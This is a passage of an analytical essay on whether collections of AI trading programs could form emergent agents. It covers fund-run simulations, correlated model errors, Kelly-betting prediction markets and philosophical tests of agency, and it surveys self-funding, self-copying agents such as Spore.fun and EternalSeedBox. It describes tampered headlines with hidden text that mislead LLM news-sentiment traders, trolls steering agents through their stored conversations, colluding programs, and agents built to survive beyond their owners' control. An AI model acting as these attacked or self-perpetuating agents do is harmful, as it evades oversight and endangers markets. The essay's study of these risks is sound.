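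The scheme also requires other traders who lose money to it. It appeared when trend following was strong and the arbitrageurs could not fully correct the price. Real markets contain trend followers, but also traders who would profit by selling early in a bubble. How often the scheme would work in practice depends largely on how much money the early sellers can commit.

### Runs on a fund

Learning programs can also settle on the same behaviour when it hurts them. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a mutual fund whose investors are either Q-learning programs or language-model agents. Each investor decides whether to redeem its shares early or stay until the fund's investment pays off.

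A fund like this can suffer a run. Suppose everyone invests $1, investors who redeem early get their dollar back, and each dollar left invested returns $1.10. To pay out $1 early, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets in a hurry. If no one redeems, everyone gets $1.10. If 40% redeem, the fund uses up half its assets, and the other 60% share what is left and get about 92 cents each. Staying is better only if fewer than about 27% of the others redeem.

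Economic theory predicts that all investors will redeem when the investment is very poor and all will stay when it is very good. In between, either can happen, depending on what investors believe the others will do. Both kinds of program behaved as predicted at the extremes. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs settled on a sharp threshold, so that either all of them redeemed or none did. The language-model agents split between redeeming and staying. Even with identical prompts, they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, each belief consistent with its own reasoning.

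Anand and colleagues then added a risk that the investment would fail, without changing its average return. This should not affect investors who care only about the average, and it barely affected the language-model agents. But all the Q-learning programs redeemed even when the investment was strong, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work.

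They attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner overreacts to a bad experience by avoiding whatever led to it. Suppose staying pays $1.50 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.20, while redeeming always pays $1. A program with α = 0.1 starts with the correct estimate of $1.20 for staying. One failure lowers the estimate to $1.08, and a second in a row lowers it to about $0.97. Redeeming now looks better, so the program redeems and learns more about staying only when an occasional random choice makes it stay. Over enough rounds, two failures in a row are almost certain. In a fund, each program that starts redeeming also makes staying worse for the rest.

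A similar mechanism made Dou and colleagues' programs give up large orders. Shared caution raised those programs' trading profits at other people's expense, but in the fund it caused a run that left the programs there worse off. Both results came from a mistake the programs were stuck with, not from a strategy.

The language-model agents did better when each received a slightly different private signal about the investment instead of the exact facts. They then formed similar expectations of one another and redeemed at close to the threshold that theory predicts. The same change made the Q-learning programs do worse, and some kept redeeming when they should have stayed. Runs on the fund therefore depend on how the programs learn and how information reaches investors, as well as on the state of the fund. No unplanned collective appeared among the language-model agents either, and their disagreement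 in the simplest version of the game suggests that similar programs do not necessarily coordinate.

### When programs share their errors

A common worry is that firms using the same model will make the same trades. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a well-designed market can produce fairly efficient results even when individual traders are naive, but only if their errors are independent. Programs that run the same model or train on similar data may share their errors.

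Suppose N programs each estimate the value of a share, with errors that have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is c. The standard deviation of their average error is then

σ √( c + (1 − c)/N )

If each program is typically off by $1 and the errors are independent, the average of 100 programs is typically off by ten cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is off by about 46 cents, and adding a million more programs would only reduce that to about 45. Even a modest correlation therefore removes much of the benefit of having many traders.

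This is consistent with *Ex Machina*, where the agents disagreed about what the other investors would do. That question had no single answer in the game, but copies of one model may well agree on whether a headline is good news for a company.

Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen studied nearly a million fund holdings and found that they had grown more similar as AI use spread, especially among the firms that used it most, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. In their model, a profitable trading signal could lose half its excess return in about eighteen months, compared with five to seven years before AI was widespread.

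The two trends in the holdings data went together, but this doesn't establish that AI caused the similarity. Firms that adopt AI may already have resembled each other in size, clients or investment style. The computer-driven funds of August 2007 also held many of the same shares, long before language models. Herding moves prices when funds buy or sell the same shares at the same time, and funds can own the same shares without doing that.

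Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov tested shared errors more directly, in work The Straits Times also describes. They built ten trading models that used language models to judge the tone of financial news, and all ten made money over fourteen months. The researchers then altered headlines in ways a human reader would barely notice, such as replacing letters with near-identical characters or adding hidden text. Every model was vulnerable, and in the worst case, tampering with the news about one share on one day cut a model's total return by about 18 percentage points. If many firms used such models, one false headline could make them all trade the same way at once, even if none of their programs had learned anything about the others.

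## When would a collection of trading programs count as an agent?

A crowd of traders can share an error, but it can also work out something none of its members knows. The clearest example is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 53 cents amounts to a forecast that the event has a 53% chance of happening.

### A market that learns while its traders don't

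Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied markets in which every trader uses the Kelly rule to decide how much to bet. Betting everything on a favourable gamble maximises expected profit, but someone who keeps doing it will almost certainly go bankrupt. The Kelly rule instead picks the fraction of the bettor's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If the price is m and a trader thinks the event has a higher probability p, she bets this fraction of her wealth on it:

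(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is lower than m, she bets (m − p)/m of her wealth against the event. The two sides balance when the price is

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where wᵢ is trader i's share of everyone's wealth. The price is therefore an average of the traders' beliefs in which richer traders count for more.

Suppose an optimist, a moderate and a pessimist start with $100 each. They give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively, and never change their minds. The price is 0.533. The optimist bets $78.57 on the event, the moderate bets $6.25 against it, and the pessimist bets $62.50 against it. The event happens, so the optimist wins the $68.75 that the other two staked. The optimist, moderate and pessimist now hold 0.5625, 0.3125 and 0.125 of the total wealth, respectively. If they bet again on the same kind of event, the price will be 0.6875.

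The forecast has risen from 53% to 69%, although none of the three traders has changed their beliefs. A statistician who at first thought the three equally likely to be right would raise her forecast by the same amount. After the event, Bayes' rule gives the optimist a probability of (1/3 × 0.9) ÷ 0.533, or 0.5625, and the other two 0.3125 and 0.125. These probabilities equal the traders' wealth shares, and Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that they always match, whatever the traders believe and whether or not the event happens.

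Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders betting 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. Each trader had a random, fixed belief about that probability. The price closely followed how often the event had happened so far. The event happened in ten of the first 15 rounds, and by then most of the money belonged to traders whose belief was near two thirds. The researchers write of the market's "composite agent", which updates its forecast correctly even though no individual trader adapts.

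The market's forecasts can also be only a limited amount worse than any trader's. Each forecast receives a penalty of ln(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The market's total penalty can never exceed a trader's by more than ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. For the optimist, the moderate and the pessimist, that limit is ln 3, or about 1.1. It stays the same for any number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

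But the price can only settle near a belief that one of the traders holds. If the event happened 60% of the time, the moderate's forecasts would be the best of the three. He would end up with nearly all the money, and the price would settle near 0.5. The simulation did better because, whatever the frequency, some of its 100 traders held beliefs close to it.

### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that every trader uses the Kelly rule, or at least bets as if using it. It also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price and what the price might reveal about other traders' information. An auctioneer matches the bets without taking a profit, so wealth moves between traders but the total stays the same. Each bet must also settle with a clear answer.

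Share trading meets none of these conditions. Managers of large funds worry a great deal about moving the price, and the evolved program in Mizuta's experiment made its money by doing so. Investors add and withdraw money. A share has no settlement day on which everyone learns what it was worth.

Even small departures from the Kelly rule change how the price behaves. Many gamblers bet only part of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. Betting a fifth of it is equivalent to betting the full amount on a belief that weights one's own opinion at one fifth and the market price at four fifths. In a simulation with such traders, recent events affected the price too much, and it kept jumping around after the true frequency had become fairly clear. If some traders follow entirely different rules, a Kelly bettor who forecasts worse than they do can still grow rich and then pull the price towards a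 poor forecast.

The result is best read as a proof that a market can compute something none of its traders computes. It doesn't establish how well actual markets do this, though there is some encouraging evidence about averaging. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest in which a plain average of everyone's predictions beat 99.7% of participants.

Computing may not be enough to make the market an agent. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) credits markets with "emergent intelligence", and the three-trader market does have something like a belief. It is much harder to say what the market wants, because it does nothing with its forecast, which would be just as good if nobody ever looked at it.

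Hammond and colleagues separate emergent capabilities from emergent goals for this reason. In one of their examples of an emergent capability, a program that picks actions based only on the present is combined with a second program that only rates actions, and together they can plan far ahead. A group could also, in principle, have a goal that it was incapable of achieving. The Kelly market has an emergent capability, but showing that it also has a goal requires a test designed to find one.

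### Three tests of agency

Dennett defines an agent as a system that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the "intentional stance". Taking this stance means assuming that the system has beliefs and goals, and expecting it to do whatever serves those goals if the beliefs are true. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) applies this definition to companies and machines. The stance works for people and complex animals but is useless for a volcano, because physics predicts eruptions better than assumptions about beliefs and goals do.

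A test based only on what a system does can wrongly identify something as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Because the rock stops the water so well, a test that looks for behaviour well suited to some objective could count it as an agent, even though it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

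Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...". A policy here is the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

The simplest example is a mouse on a patch of ice with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the opposite way from where it meant to go one time in four. Going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time, so it goes right. If the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should head left to slide right.

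In the second half of the test, the experimenters break the link between actions and results. If they hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about the ice only because of the cheese. Sea level fails this half of the test. It also responds to changes in the world, but it would rise with the temperature whether or not it flooded anything.

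The changes have to last, and the system needs some way to detect them. A single unexpected event only shows what the existing policy does in an unusual situation.

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say an agent needs internal states that represent how things are (beliefs), internal states that represent how it would like things to be (goals), and a capacity to act on the two together. These conditions are necessary and sufficient, according to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016). The conditions don't require a brain or consciousness, so an organisation can meet them.

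List argues that some groups really are agents, and he starts from how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists predict the behaviour of companies, and political scientists that of states, with the same models they use for rational individuals. He says that if the best explanation of a group's behaviour has to treat the group as an agent, there is a provisional reason to believe that it is one, much as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields because their best explanations need them. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, because calling them an agent explains nothing. Workers on strike don't qualify either, because each worker's own reasons are enough to explain what they do together.

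Not everyone accepts that group agents exist. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with an account, based on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work, of how individuals align their intentions. The difference matters more for a market than for a company, because both accounts of a company start from people who mean to work together, and most market participants don't.

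### From a fixed program to a whole market

The three tests agree about some systems and disagree about others.

| | Does assuming goals improve prediction? | Does it adapt if its actions have new effects? | Does it have beliefs and goals that it acts on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed execution program | Hardly | No, unless its designers count as part of it | Only in a very thin sense |
| One learning trader | Yes | Yes while it is learning | Yes, simple ones |
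| Colluding learners | For each program, yes; for the group, hardly | As separate agents | Not as a group |
| Trading firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole market | Rarely | Not for any goal proposed so far | Something like beliefs, but no clear goal |

**A fixed execution program.** The behavior of the fund company's program in the Flash Crash is easier to predict from its one-line 9% rule than by assuming it wanted a good price for its client. Under that assumption, the program should have slowed down as the price collapsed, but it didn't.

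The selling program fails Kenton and colleagues' test for the same reason a thermostat does. If someone secretly swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. The selling program likewise kept to its rule when heavy volume no longer meant there were plenty of buyers. But a thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The fund company had used more careful methods for an earlier sale, so the company and its programs together could adapt too.

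List and Pettit's conditions are easier to meet, at least on a generous reading. The stored volume could count as a belief, the 9% target as a goal, and each order as an action. List accepts that agents can be very simple but suggests that some limited AI systems are better seen as advanced tools. The word "agent" seems to add nothing here.

A single Q-learning trading program that is still learning is a good example of an agent on all three tests. Its estimates of what each action is worth serve as beliefs, and its reward serves as a goal. If the exchange starts charging a heavy fee for large orders, the program will try some large orders, earn less from them, and switch to small ones. If the exchange then abolishes the fee, the program may switch back.

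If the firm stops the training and uses the finished policy, the program will keep placing large orders and paying the fee. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the frozen policy usually isn't. This distinction affects how to interpret some of the experiments on collusion. The retaliation that Dou and colleagues provoked was part of a policy the programs had already learned, even though it looks purposeful. To find out whether the programs would learn a different policy, researchers would have to change the market permanently and let them train again.

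**Colluding learners.** Joint profit is the natural goal to suggest for a group of colluding programs, but each program's pursuit of its own profit usually explains the same behaviour. A useful test therefore has to put the programs in a situation where pursuing joint profit would lead to different behaviour from pursuing individual profit.

In the earlier contract example, two speculating programs each make $1,800 if both hold back and buy 300 contracts. Suppose the exchange now charges only the first program $1,000 for every round in which it trades. If both carry on as before, the first makes $800 and the second $1,800, for a total of $2,600. If the first stops trading forever, the second can buy 600 contracts by itself and make $3,600.

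A single agent maximizing joint profit would retire the first program, whereas a program maximizing only its own profit would keep trading, because $800 is better than nothing. The total is 600 contracts either way, so the experimenter needs to know which program placed the orders. The sacrifice also has to be permanent. If the programs could take turns, each might give way in some rounds because the other repaid it later, which wouldn't require a common goal.

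Dou and colleagues rewarded each program only for its own profit, so the first program would presumably stay in the market. If so, the two programs are separate agents whose strategies fit together.

The same method would help with the fifty firms whose programs keep a share's price swinging within a profitable range. Suppose a new fee makes the swings unprofitable for ten of the firms, while the fifty together still make money. If the ten firms' programs had time to learn this and still kept trading at a loss, with no prospect of repayment, their own goals would no longer explain their behaviour, but a collective goal might.

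Even then, programs that shared a goal could still be separate agents. Kenton and colleagues found that their procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent when a person and a robot assistant have the same goal. It would probably make the same mistake with two programs from one firm that were both rewarded for the firm's total profit. In that case nothing emergent would have happened, since the firm chose the goal.

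The number of agents can also depend on what the researcher records. In one common design for a learning system, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" picks the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents if the researcher records everything, but only one, which pursues the reward, if the researcher leaves out the critic's ratings. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

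Recording only the total orders of colluding traders would not justify treating them as a single agent in the same way, because competing traders would also qualify. If the two speculators competed, they would buy 800 contracts between them. If each contract raised the price by two cents instead of one, they would buy 400. The total adapts as though someone had chosen it, but it leaves out the fact that the two are trying to take profit from each other. The actor and the critic have no such conflict.

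A trading firm passes all three tests easily. It has beliefs in the form of risk reports and forecasts, its directors set targets, and its staff act on both. If an exchange raises its fees, we can predict that the firm will send its orders elsewhere, even if we don't know which employee will decide. List thinks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any person does. The firm still counts as an agent when its staff disagree about what it should do, as long as treating it as one explains what it does overall.

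A firm shows that a group agent need not be mysterious. But people founded it for a purpose and gave it procedures for pursuing that purpose, so it is not a case of emergent agency. (Whether a group agent can also deserve blame is a further question.)

A whole market has something like beliefs, in the form of prices. To test whether it has a goal, we would first have to propose what that goal might be.

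Accurate prices are one candidate. In the Kelly market, prices become accurate because money flows to traders who forecast well. If the exchange paid a bonus for every contract a trader bought, whatever the outcome, traders would buy more and the price would rise above the best forecast. As long as the bonus lasted, nothing in the market would push the price back. Dou and colleagues' simulated market likewise stayed inaccurate as long as its programs colluded.

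Another possible goal is to maximize the traders' total profit. A single agent with that goal would stop adding money to a strategy before it lost its edge, but the nine firms that discovered the same strategy in an earlier example kept adding money and competed away most of the profit.

Some other goal might do better, but finding it in a live market would be difficult. A researcher would have to change the effects of trading while holding everything else fixed, then wait for thousands of firms to respond. Kenton and colleagues think this approach is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. Hammond and colleagues suggest extending causal tests of this kind to many agents at once, but warn that methods for finding one program's goals may not transfer easily to a group.

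### Why a market need not behave like one chooser

Instead of running these experiments, one might try to derive the market's goal from the goals of its members. If every trader is trying to get something, perhaps the market is trying to get some combination of those things. Economists have used a similar idea for decades in many models that replace millions of different consumers with one "representative agent", whose choices are supposed to match the consumers' combined choices.

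The combined choices of several traders can be inconsistent even when each trader chooses consistently. Suppose two funds each have $12 to spend on shares A and B. The first always buys six B shares and spends the rest on A. The second always buys six A shares and spends the rest on B.

- When A costs $1 and B costs $2, the first fund buys 6 B, and the second buys 6 A and 3 B. Together they hold 6 A and 9 B.
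- When A costs $2 and B costs $1, the first fund buys 6 B and 3 A, and the second buys 6 A. Together they hold 9 A and 6 B.

Suppose one investor had made all these purchases. At the first prices, she spent $24 on 6 A and 9 B when she could have bought 9 A and 6 B for $21, so she apparently preferred the first combination. At the second prices, she spent $24 on 9 A and 6 B when she could have bought 6 A and 9 B for $21, so she apparently preferred the second. No fixed set of preferences explains both choices, although each fund followed a fixed rule throughout.

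In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied economies in which people trade what they own and everyone has consistent preferences. They proved that almost any pattern of total demand could arise in such an economy, provided it meets three mild conditions. Total demand can't jump suddenly when prices change slightly, it must depend only on relative prices, and the value of what people want to buy must equal the value of what they want to sell.

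This is true even if everyone has the same preferences, as long as they own different things and the mix of goods they want changes as they get richer. By analogy, a thousand copies of one trading program, each with a different amount of capital, need not behave like one copy with all their capital.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that reducing a varied group to one maximiser is "unjustified" and usually misleading, even when every member of the group is a maximiser. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, later looked for an agent whose preferences have the same structure as those of the people it represents. Such an agent exists only if, among other things, each person's utility is linear in what they receive, meaning that their millionth dollar is worth as much to them as their first.

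One can also start with a group's combined behavior and ask what single individual would have chosen it. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, did this with a model economy of varied households that could not fully insure themselves or freely adjust their working hours. A single household making the same overall choices would have needed preferences that either kept changing or took a form that economists consider implausible, even though none of the households in the model had such preferences.

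The Kelly market avoids this problem and behaves like a single forecaster because its traders differ only in their beliefs and wealth. They all have the same attitude to risk, and a trader with twice the wealth places bets twice as large. Under another common assumption about risk, the price is still an average of beliefs, but a geometric one. Trading firms also differ in their clients, time horizons and risk limits, so there is little reason to expect their orders to combine in the same way.

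These results don't rule out a market being an agent. If total demand can take almost any shape, it can also take the shape of a single consistent chooser's demand. An emergent goal also wouldn't have to represent what the members want, just as a termite colony can build a mound without any termite wanting one. The results show only that a market doesn't necessarily have a goal just because its traders do, so a researcher still has to look for the market's goal in its behaviour.

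### Agency in degrees

People are inconsistent too. A person who chooses tea over coffee on Monday might choose coffee over tea on Tuesday, and he would still count as an agent. One could therefore reply that agency comes in degrees, and that a market may have some of it even if it is not perfectly rational.

Several accounts of agency support this reply. List allows agents to range from very simple to very complex. Dennett's test depends on how useful it is to predict a system from its goals, and usefulness is a matter of degree. Kenton and colleagues observe that even people can be almost perfect agents in one situation and easily manipulated tools in another. They also cite a more demanding account by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who associates goal-directedness with self-awareness, planning, concern for consequences, scale, coherence and flexibility. A market would do well on scale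 and flexibility but badly on coherence, for the reasons Kirman gives. No one has shown that a market plans in any way that its participants don't.

We could measure a system's degree of agency by making many lasting changes to its surroundings and counting how often it finds a new route to the same goal. A frozen policy would score close to zero. A learning trader would score well on most changes but badly on a few. For example, the programs that gave up large orders after some bad luck might not resume them if they became profitable. We would still have to specify a market's goal before scoring it this way.

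The score also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If an exchange made up entirely of fixed programs introduced a fee for large orders, no program would change, but firms would shut down the programs that lost money and copy those that didn't. A year later, most of the remaining programs would place small orders. The programs and the firms together would have adapted, though each firm was responding to its own profits.

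If the system is defined to include regulators, it pursues stability to some extent, since officials tend to write new rules after a crash. But stability is a goal the officials openly hold, so although including them makes the market look more like an agent, it also makes that agent look more designed.

People worry about an emergent agent because it might keep finding ways around attempts to stop it. If the standard for agency is lowered, showing that a system meets it gives less reason for that worry. For example, calling a market an agent because its prices combine information well does not by itself give any reason to think it would try to get around a trading halt.

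## Could such an agent sustain itself and cause a catastrophe?

An agent that no one designed could do lasting harm only if it kept running. An ordinary trading program stops when its owner closes the account or switches off the computer. An agent without a willing owner would need control of some assets, enough income to pay for computing, and access to markets. To adapt over generations, as strategies do when firms copy the profitable ones, it would also need to copy itself with variations.

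A collective spread across many firms might get all of this from the firms. If each of the fifty programs that kept a share's price swinging earned its owner a profit, the owners would pay for the computers, keep their exchange memberships and copy the programs, without knowing that they were sustaining anything larger. But each owner could switch off its own program, and would have a reason to once it stopped making money.

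Some developers have tried to build agents that can survive without an owner's support. These agents aren't emergent, because their developers gave them the task of surviving, but they show which of these needs a program can already meet.

### The Spore.fun experiment

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a service that rents out computing power, launched Spore.fun in December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for about four months. They collected more than 17,000 of the first agent's posts, traced the agents' transactions and interviewed the developers.

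Each agent was a program built around a language model. It began by issuing its own memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mostly because of jokes and publicity, and promoted it on the social network X. Money from the token was meant to pay for the agent's computing. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could create child agents with slightly altered settings. If the token missed that target by a deadline, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down.

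Controlling a cryptocurrency wallet requires its private key, a long secret number. Spore.fun kept each agent's key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read, so in principle only the program could spend the money. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes another agent with sole control of its X account, though people had to set up the system first.

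The copying worked as planned. The first agent produced two children, followed by generations of six, four and one. But by 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants were gone. The original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a token valued at $1.1 million.

A token's total value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. If an agent issues a billion tokens and someone pays $50 for 100,000 of them, the total is $500,000, even if no one paid anything for the rest. Spore.fun's test for reproduction therefore measured publicity at least as much as income. Hu and Rong found that waves of hype influenced an agent's success more than any trait in its code did.

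The agents were also vulnerable to "snipers", some of them bots, who watched the wallets that paid for new launches and immediately bought up each new token's first supply. After this wiped out one generation, the developers wrote a patch that spread each launch over seven candidate tokens, and later one that abandoned any launch with suspicious early buying. These defences came from people rather than from mutation and selection, although Phala advertises that its agents "evolve without human intervention". People also influenced the inherited traits. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes votes in which a parent's token holders decided its children's characteristics.

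Some of the variation was unplanned. The first two children, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. After briefly holding separate conversations on X, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' stored conversations and the randomness of language models, not to any real intention. These stored conversations also made the agents easy to manipulate. Trolls repeated an insult until an agent began to echo it. Experience can make copies diverge, but both lines died out, so there is no sign that the divergence helped either survive.

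### Agents that pay for their own servers

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a simpler system built without a language model or a memecoin. The program runs on a rented server, pays the rent in Bitcoin and shares freely licensed videos. Every twelve hours it checks its funds and may extend its lease, create a child on a new server, or do nothing. A server about to lose its lease sends its remaining money to the richest known server. EternalSeedBox doesn't trade, but a trading agent would also have to earn more than it costs to run.

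A server creates a child only if it could then still afford at least

60 (1 + c) days

of rent, where c is an inherited "caution" value. With c = 0.5, it must keep enough for 90 days. The child's own value is

c′ = c + 0.2 (0.5 − c) + ε

where ε is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.05. A parent with a caution of 0.7 therefore has children that average 0.66.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program in a simulation with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the server market. Given €10,000 and no income, it grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. These results mostly follow from the price of a server. At €98 a month, €10,000 pays for about 102 server-months, or 93 days for each of the 33 servers, which is close to the median server's actual life of 90 days.

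In a second run, the researchers gave the fleet an income of ten times the rent, partly because the simulated network lost about half of the payments. The fleet was still going after 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. This shows that the program can copy and maintain itself if someone pays it generously, but the run didn't test whether anyone would.

The less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster when money was coming in. The more cautious ones were supposed to survive better when it stopped, but they died slightly more often. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. The population figures support this less strongly, because on day 450 the most cautious group made up 43% of the servers and the least cautious 40%. Caution was the only trait that varied, so no line of servers could have evolved a new way to earn money.

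Other researchers had tried something similar on a blockchain. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a self-copying program that ran in 2022 on a test version of Ethereum. Coins on a test network have no real value, so the run tested whether the program could copy itself but not whether it could earn money.

Several projects in 2026 gave language-model agents real budgets. The best known is probably Conway, founded by Sigil Wen, which publishes a template for an agent called Automaton. Conway summarises its rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to the crypto publication Bankless, Conway combined existing parts, such as wallets and automatic payments, so that an agent has to earn its running costs.

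*Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports Wen's claims that thousands of these agents were already running autonomously and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes as they competed for revenue, partly on prediction markets. The dollar figure measures spending, not earnings. The agents depend on Conway more than the word "autonomous" suggests. According to an article on the site of OKX, a crypto exchange, Conway's cloud service is closed source and the agents reach their language models through Conway's own server.

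Another platform, Build or die, charged its agents for every use of a language model and shut them down when they ran out of money. Its *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* claims that many agents earn money and that those covering their costs "live indefinitely". But the featured agent in its *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* ran for 26 days and made only 49 sales, all to other bots. It advertised a service at one cent per use, and at that price the sales would have brought in 49 cents. The platform's log also includes an agent that started up 950 times without finding a customer. The whole first season has since gone offline.

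samiopenlife, in *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, gives a similar account in the voice of an AI agent. It spent $30 a day and earned about 63 cents. One publishing site banned its account, another suspended it, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids. The figures are self-reported, but a promoter would have little reason to invent them.

An agent that spends $30 a day and earns 10% a year on its investments would need about $110,000 of capital to break even. The surviving Spore.fun agent had roughly that much, but selling tokens to speculators is a different skill from investing. If computing became ten times cheaper, $11,000 would be enough, so the capital required could fall quickly even if agents became no better at trading.

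### Bots on prediction markets

Prediction markets suit small automated traders because anyone can connect a program and each contract settles with a clear answer. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building such a program with Anthropic's Claude Code. The program reads news and social media, uses a language model to estimate probabilities, sizes its bets with the Kelly rule, and trades day and night without supervision.

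The commentary cites second-hand reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, belong to bots, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. One person can have many wallets, so the agents' share of the money could be much larger or smaller than their share of the wallets. A profitable bot also may not be an AI agent, since a fixed program could make money from price differences between exchanges.

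These bots have access to a venue and sometimes make a profit, but their owners supply the accounts and computers. People also do the copying, by imitating one another's successful bots.

| Case | Who built it? | Where did the money come from? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun | Tong and Phala's developers | People who bought the tokens | The developers, who had a "kill switch" |
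| EternalSeedBox | Dogariu and Pouwelse | The researchers, in a simulation | Anyone who controlled the code repository, because every server installed new code automatically |
| Conway's agents | Wen's project wrote the template | Server credits and anything the agents earned | Conway, by withdrawing servers or access to models |
| Build or die's agents | The platform and its users | Starting budgets and small sales | The platform |
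| The prediction-market bot | The hydrologist, with an AI coding tool | The hydrologist | The hydrologist, the exchanges or the supplier of the language model |

Companies that provide access can also stop an agent, as X could have done by suspending Spore.fun's accounts. Regulated exchanges and brokers know who their customers are and can close an account, which is a strong objection to the idea of an unstoppable trading agent. The objection is weaker where an agent needs no one's permission. Hu and Rong describe markets that rent out computing for cryptocurrency, where an agent that lost one machine could move to another. A collective spread across fifty firms would also be difficult to cut off, because an exchange would have to notice that the fifty accounts belonged together and then turn away fifty customers who were paying fees and perhaps breaking no rule.

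### A crash that spreads

Automated trading could also cause a disaster so quickly that it wouldn't matter whether an agent could sustain itself. The CNA commentary describes a scenario in which a medium-sized country, such as Turkey or Brazil, publishes an ambiguous budget. Thousands of bots using similar language models interpret it as bad news and sell the country's bonds. Investors demand a sharply higher interest rate, the currency falls, and other programs sell because prices have become volatile, all before central bank officials can agree on a response. The government then has to borrow at crisis rates, so the bots' mistaken forecast comes true.

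That last step depends on how long the higher rates last. Suppose a government owes 60% of a year's national income and replaces a fifth of that debt each year. If its borrowing rate is six percentage points higher for one year, its annual interest bill rises by 0.72% of national income. If the higher rate lasts five years, the government will have replaced all its debt, and the extra bill reaches 3.6% of national income a year. If the rate returns to normal the next morning, the government pays almost nothing extra unless it was selling bonds that day.

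The crashes that investigators have studied most closely were short. The Flash Crash mostly reversed within half an hour, and the jump in US government bonds in 2014 took about twelve minutes. This is good evidence that automated crashes usually end quickly, but it doesn't prove that they always will. Even if each crash had a 14% chance of not reversing, there would be about a one in twenty chance that twenty in a row all reversed. The recoveries also needed buyers who had money and disagreed with the sellers, and programs that share their errors would provide fewer such buyers.

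A brief crash can also do permanent damage by bankrupting someone. A bank or fund that borrowed heavily may have to sell when prices are lowest, and it doesn't get its money back when the market recovers. If it owes money to banks, the losses can spread.

According to CNA, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that the financial system's use of advanced AI did not yet pose a systemic risk, but that the risks could increase rapidly. The hydrologist objects that the committee monitors regulated firms but overlooks individuals with bots. The criticism is fair, but the commentary goes too far in claiming that a bot trading $10,000 contributes to the danger in the same way as one trading $10 million. It would take a thousand of the smaller bots, all trading in the same direction at once, to match the larger one. For now, large funds running similar models are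 probably a greater danger than hobbyists doing the same on their laptops.

This kind of disaster doesn't require an emergent agent, or even learning programs. Shared errors and forced selling would be enough.

### Wealth and influence without direction

A slower danger is that systems no one directs could accumulate wealth and use it. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* links projects like Conway to "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of society bit by bit as AI takes over the work that gave them influence. Critch and Russell's fictional web of automated companies ends with a similar loss of control.

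The agents tested so far are a very long way from sustaining themselves and causing a catastrophe. Even a successful agent that started with $1 million and earned 20% a year after costs would take about 38 years to reach $1 billion, and most trading strategies become less profitable long before they have that much money invested.

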